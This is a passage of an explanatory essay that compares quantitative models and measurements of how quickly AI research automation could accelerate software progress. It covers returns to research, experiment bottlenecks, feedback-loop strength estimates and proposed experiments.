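Over a whole year, the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. But feedback makes short bursts of extreme speed about twice as common, or more, as they would be with only the initial boost from automation. Whether a year of AI progress will be manageable therefore depends mainly on how much automation speeds up research on the first day, but whether there will be a few months of extreme speed depends much more on r.

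The estimate of that first-day boost is uncertain. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. In their formula this speeds up software progress only about 15 times, because parallel copies duplicate work and experiments don't get faster. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers implying a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for a single total, and about 28 times when asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have used up some of the easy gains by then. They reach the same broad conclusion when they model a gradual approach to full automation.

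Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times as fast for a year without a major change in how AI works. Their reason is that 30 years of progress would need software to improve by about 30 factors of ten, and the highest ceiling they sample is 16. In the LessWrong discussion of their paper, Davidson accepted that the uncertainty about the ceiling is much wider than the range he used, and that a better range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. A critic there complained that a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation (one that runs a model many times on random draws) suggests more evidence than exists. Davidson replied that precise equations make it easy for others to change an assumption and see what happens. The table above is an example, but the critic is right that the percentages measure Davidson and Houlden's uncertainty and not a frequency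 in the world.

Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten. Using their own model, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario of *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

### Forecasts of the approach to automation

Two groups have since modelled the years before full automation. METR's *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026) draws 40 trajectories, sampling every parameter independently. In most of them, AI performs 99 per cent of AI research by the early to mid 2030s. Software grows more slowly than an exponential, "but very fast". A curve with p below 1 can do this if it starts steeply enough.

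In METR's model, automating a fraction f of the work makes a human workforce L equivalent to one of size L/(1 − f). At 100 per cent automation the formula would give infinite labour, so it applies only before full automation. A soft curve in this model could therefore still be followed by a hard takeoff once the last task is automated.

The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025 as a successor to the one behind *AI 2027*. One of its parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the AI's time horizon on coding tasks becomes. If each doubling needs 10 per cent less growth in effective compute than the one before, infinitely many doublings need only ten times as much growth as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. If each doubling needs as much growth as the last, the horizon never becomes infinite. A reader who tried this second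 setting found that the model's automated coder did not arrive until 2042. This threshold is like the one at p = 1, but it applies before coding is automated, and the modeller's choice of this parameter determines which side of it the forecast is on.

The critic titotal had already examined the earlier models in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Both models depend on METR's time horizon measurements. titotal thought METR's work was decent but pointed out that nobody had yet replicated or formally reviewed it, and that the human testers were not top experts and didn't know the material well. Kokotajlo and a co-author accepted a few of titotal's corrections to their forecast and paid a $500 bounty for them, but maintained that its main conclusion held. titotal said the December 2025 version lacked an attempt to check the model against real data.

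Forecasts of AI research can be checked in this way as the years pass, but nobody can check a simulated rise far beyond human ability until it happens. The objection is therefore strongest against models meant to describe what comes after automation, including Davidson and Houlden's, and weaker against METR's, whose predictions for the next few years can already be proved wrong.

Some critics think the models make takeoff look too soft. The research group Epoch AI built one model, GATE, to study how automation affects the economy. In *GATE review*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found it comprehensible but thought it mishandled the most important questions, such as how quickly returns to software research fall as software nears its limits and how much better AI becomes at research with more training. He also asked whether very capable AI could speed up the building of chip factories,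 or bypass today's chip industry with something like nanotechnology. In his opinion, the model's answers amount to ignoring superhuman performance. If so, a human-paced result from GATE is no evidence about whether soft takeoff is a small target, since Yudkowsky's argument begins where AI becomes better at research than people. But nobody has measured how fast a factory designed by superhuman engineers can be built, so any model that includes such engineers has to rely on a guess, and that guess largely determines whether its takeoff is soft.

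## What measurements say about the parameters

Some parameters in these models can't be measured yet, such as how fast superhuman engineers could build a chip factory. Researchers have estimated others, including how fast AI software becomes more efficient, how much research that takes and how much AI contributes to that research. The estimates are rough, partly because AI companies hold the best data and publish little of it.

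### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) illustrates the returns ratio r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, with a toy model in which research consists of writing papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, each doubling is a quarter shorter than the one before, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. In the first case, cumulative research roughly triples with every doubling, so r is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. In the second, r is log 2 / log 1.5, or about 1.7.

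To estimate r for real software, researchers need to know how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. They usually measure efficiency by the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. On this measure, efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and every four months in systems that play Go, over a shorter period. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of eight months for language models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Forethought settled on about six months for AI software in general, because Epoch's figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.

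The range of estimates has since widened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that efficiency grows threefold a year in pretraining, and 3.5-fold or tenfold a year across the whole development process. Another study estimates that pretraining efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. These rates correspond to doubling times from 3.6 to about 20 months.

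Research effort is harder to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, began by counting published papers, as earlier studies had done. Their central estimate of r was above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models, but the range of estimates was wide enough to include values below 1. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas that come from others. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision.

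METR measured effort more directly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speed, or around $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, less than three years of one person's work. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. It is also an average, and r depends on whether the later gains took more hours than the early ones.

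Ho and Whitfill's other method uses OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put the growth of efficiency at 1.1 a year, meaning a threefold rise (e^1.1 ≈ 3). Spending on computing power grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave computing power a weight of about two thirds, its estimated share of research spending. This gives

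r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The weights have little effect on r, which varies only between 0.99 and 0.93 across Ho and Whitfill's range for the share of computing power, 0.59 to 0.75. The growth rate of software efficiency has a much larger effect, as the table shows by keeping OpenAI's inputs the same and using each published estimate of efficiency growth in the formula.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r from OpenAI's inputs | r with computing power for experiments fixed |
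|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The last column is the relevant one for a software explosion. If AI takes over research and the chips stay the same, labour grows but computing power for experiments doesn't. In the Cobb–Douglas form, labour has a third of the weight, so r falls by a factor of three. Ho and Whitfill found that this reduction puts all their estimates of r below 1.

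Davidson and Houlden also adjusted for experiments, but their median for r was 1.2. They made a further adjustment for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous, and much of the disagreement about r comes from this step. Ho and Whitfill accept that the returns to intelligence might be extremely high, since unlimited copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. But if we also count intelligence as an output of research, that output has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which lowers r. So it isn't clear which way the correction should go.

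### Can thinking replace experiments?

Dividing r by three assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the experiment bottleneck eventually stops an explosion when the number of chips is fixed, whatever r is.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power at leading AI companies. They fitted two versions of the production function and got opposite results. When they simply counted computing power, labour and computing power could replace each other. When they measured computing power relative to the size of the largest models, assuming that bigger models need bigger experiments, a shortage of either input held back the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and note that nobody knows whether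 experiments need more computing power as training runs grow.

Spending shares indicate how important experiments are now. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. But these shares can be used only to predict how research responds to small changes. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and labour has a weight of a third today. If a laboratory got ten times as much labour for the same computing power, the weight of labour would fall to about 5 per cent. Weights that are accurate today could therefore be badly wrong after automation.

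### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop without choosing a production function. More research effort makes software more efficient, which makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1 per cent. Progress keeps accelerating without growth in staff or computing power if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1.

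They take the return to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Training a model with 2.7 times as much computing power (a factor of e) raises the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that more efficient software has the same effect. They had almost no evidence on how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, so they calculated how much it would have to add for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. The result is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

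Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic later surveyed its engineers, who reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If the 16 points produced that fourfold gain, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

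A gain of 9 per cent per point gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. This acts like the multiplication factor k, because 1 per cent more research effort leads to AI that adds another 0.56 per cent. If the loop stayed at this strength, progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as people and growing computing power alone could make it. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller productivity gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the strength between 0.14 and 0.28. For the strength to reach 1, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

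This result depends heavily on the assumed growth of software efficiency. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 per cent per point, below the estimated 9 per cent. But training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so with a tenfold gain in efficiency the index should have risen by about 25 points a year. The 16 points between the two Claude models took more than a year. Either efficiency has grown more slowly than tenfold a year, or each gain in efficiency adds less to the index than the calculation assumes.

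An average over 16 points can also hide a loop that is getting stronger. Suppose the first eight points made engineers 1.3 times as productive. To reach the fourfold total, the last eight must then have made them about three times as productive. That is a gain of 15 per cent per point, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

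Other company figures also point to a stronger loop, though all are self-reported. Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on decisions about AI research 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Lines of code and computing power are inputs to research, and neither measures how much faster the models improved. Todd judges in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

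Spending on AI agents gives a second way to estimate the missing link. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with estimates of how many extra AI workers a gain in capability is worth. By that method, the link is between 0.15 and 0.3 times the AI agents' share of the research budget for each point on the index. At 0.3, the loop would reach a strength of 1 when agents took about half of the budget. At 0.15, its strength would be just under 1 even if they took all of it.

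Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. Suppose a researcher costs $1,200 a day (eight hours at the rate METR assumed for the speedrun) and experiments cost twice as much as researchers. Agents would then account for about 14 per cent of the budget, and the loop's strength would be between 0.14 and 0.28, the same range that METR's survey implies.

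OpenAI's researchers probably cost more than $150 an hour, which would lower the result. But the calculation also assumes that the company has adjusted its budget to what agents can do, which is doubtful when spending quadruples within weeks. If spending on agents rose another sixfold, to $3,600 a day, it would make up half of the budget.

Measurements inside one company may also miss part of the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of three laboratories has a loop of strength 0.6, and each improvement at one also leads to 0.25 improvements at each of the other two. The strength of the whole network is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. Progress across the industry would then sustain its own acceleration, although each laboratory's loop would fizzle in isolation.

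### Straight lines and exponentials

People can disagree about whether AI progress is exponential because the answer depends on the measure. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The index rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, so it gains about 15 points a year. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore appears as a straight line on the index, while steady progress on METR's time horizon has looked exponential.

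Cunningham and colleagues' condition uses a third scale, on which capability is e raised to the power of the index. A gain of 15 points then multiplies capability by about three million. A thousandfold rise in effective compute takes 45 points, or three years at the recent pace, but a thousandfold rise on the third scale takes only seven points, or less than six months. If we define a takeoff as a thousandfold rise, we have to say which quantity rises. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration, like the threshold at p = 1, doesn't depend on the scale, because rescaling capability raises one of the elasticities and lowers another by the same factor.

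The straight-line trend on the index can also become steeper, and Todd reports that Epoch believes this happened in early 2024. That doesn't by itself show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because companies were also spending more and developing new kinds of models. Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Large budgets can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak, and a loop that has just become strong enough to amplify itself may grow too slowly to notice.

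### The length of a round

Burtsev assumes that an improvement in AI takes half a year to make later research more productive, an interval he calls plausible but that isn't a measurement. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this interval, the generation time, as a neglected parameter, and Cunningham and colleagues don't list it among the three biggest unknowns.

Release dates are an imperfect substitute, because a company can use a model in its research before releasing it. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending on agents jumped in late July because employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI was using the model in research about a month before its release.

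Uncertainty about the generation time matters more when the loop is stronger. The generation time hardly affects the pace when the loop's strength, k, is 0.5, but affects it greatly when k is 1.1. If k is now about 0.5, we can predict the loop's near future fairly well without knowing the generation time, but we could no longer do so as k approached 1.

### What the estimates imply for the speed of takeoff

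The next table shows what Davidson and Houlden's range for r would mean for a thousandfold rise in software efficiency. The growth exponent is p = 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 1/r), where 0.3 is their median for the gain from parallel labour. The third column starts from Forethought's six-month doubling time. The fourth shows the result if full automation first makes software research eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median.

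| r | Growth exponent p | Time at the six-month starting pace | Time after an eightfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 34 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 8 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 4.2 years | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 1.22 | 2.6 years | 4 months |

At the six-month pace, the rise takes 2 to 20 years for every r above 0.47, including every value that leads to an explosion. After the eightfold speed-up, it takes that long only for r between about 0.29 and 0.51. With that speed-up, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.32, with experiments as a bottleneck, would give about 11 years, and Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 would give six months. The initial speed-up matters more than whether r is above or below 1, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

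Crossing the threshold changes the duration of the thousandfold rise only a little. From a six-month doubling time, the rise takes 5.6 years at r = 0.9, just below the threshold, and 4.5 years at r = 1.1, just above it. After ten doublings, software would be doubling every 7.6 months in the first case and every five months in the second. Epoch's confidence interval for the doubling time of language models, 5 to 14 months, includes both. With data that imprecise, an observer might watch for five years without learning which side of the threshold AI was on.

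Even with more precise data, the estimates based on laboratories' inputs could be wrong, because they divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, which is correct only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. Suppose r is really 1, and companies suddenly double the growth rate of their research effort. Software efficiency responds gradually, so the ratio at first falls to 0.5. If λ and β in Jones's equation are both 0.5 and effort was growing threefold a year before the change, the ratio recovers to 0.75 after one year and 0.9 after two. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of computing power for coding agents could cause such a lag, so a low ratio in 2026 wouldn't show that returns had fallen.

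Past data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly. The study that found faster algorithmic progress for the largest models suggests that some new methods help only when developers have enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. If T stopped growing, capability would level off however good AI became at research, and a high r measured in the past would not predict further growth. But developers may have found methods for large models because they expected to have more chips, and with a fixed supply they might have looked for methods that suited it.

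Even knowing that the loop has passed the threshold wouldn't reveal its speed. In Burtsev's model, when the loop's strength R is slightly above 1, a small gain grows at a yearly rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

Here v is the current speed of progress, σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises, and τ is the delay before an improvement helps research. With his illustrative starting values, vσ is about 0.08 a year and τ is half a year. At R = 1.1, a small gain would take about 87 years to double. If research were extremely fast, the delay would be the only limit, and the gain would double every 3.6 years. The same loop strength can therefore produce very different speeds. The 87-year figure isn't a forecast, because these starting values assume that AI would match people around 2050 without any feedback.

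### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from past data and would now learn more from experiments. They propose giving AI researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much their progress depends on it. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. A third set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data. If the share were large, a software explosion would be less likely.

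Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying researchers and computing power together. That would be expensive, so they also offer a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The answers would indicate the elasticity of substitution. If it is 1, the speed-up from doubling both inputs equals the two separate speed-ups multiplied together. If it is below 1, doubling both gives a larger speed-up than that product. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, for example, doubling either input alone speeds up research 1.33 times, which gives a product of 1.78, while doubling both speeds it up 2 times. This difference is so small that managers would have to guess to within about 10 per cent to detect a bottleneck that could decide whether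 progress explodes.

A randomised trial could also measure how much more productive a better AI makes researchers, which is the least certain link in the loop. If the trial compared two models one point apart on the index, it would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent one, which is difficult because research output varies so much. With models five points apart, the same rates would give gains of 54 and 101 per cent, which would be easier to distinguish.

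The length of the trial matters too, because AI agents may make the easy improvements and then stall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A short trial might measure how fast the robot clears the low branches and overstate what it would add over a year. METR partly avoided this problem in its speedrun test. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing power each and started them from the 78th record, after people had made most of the easy gains.
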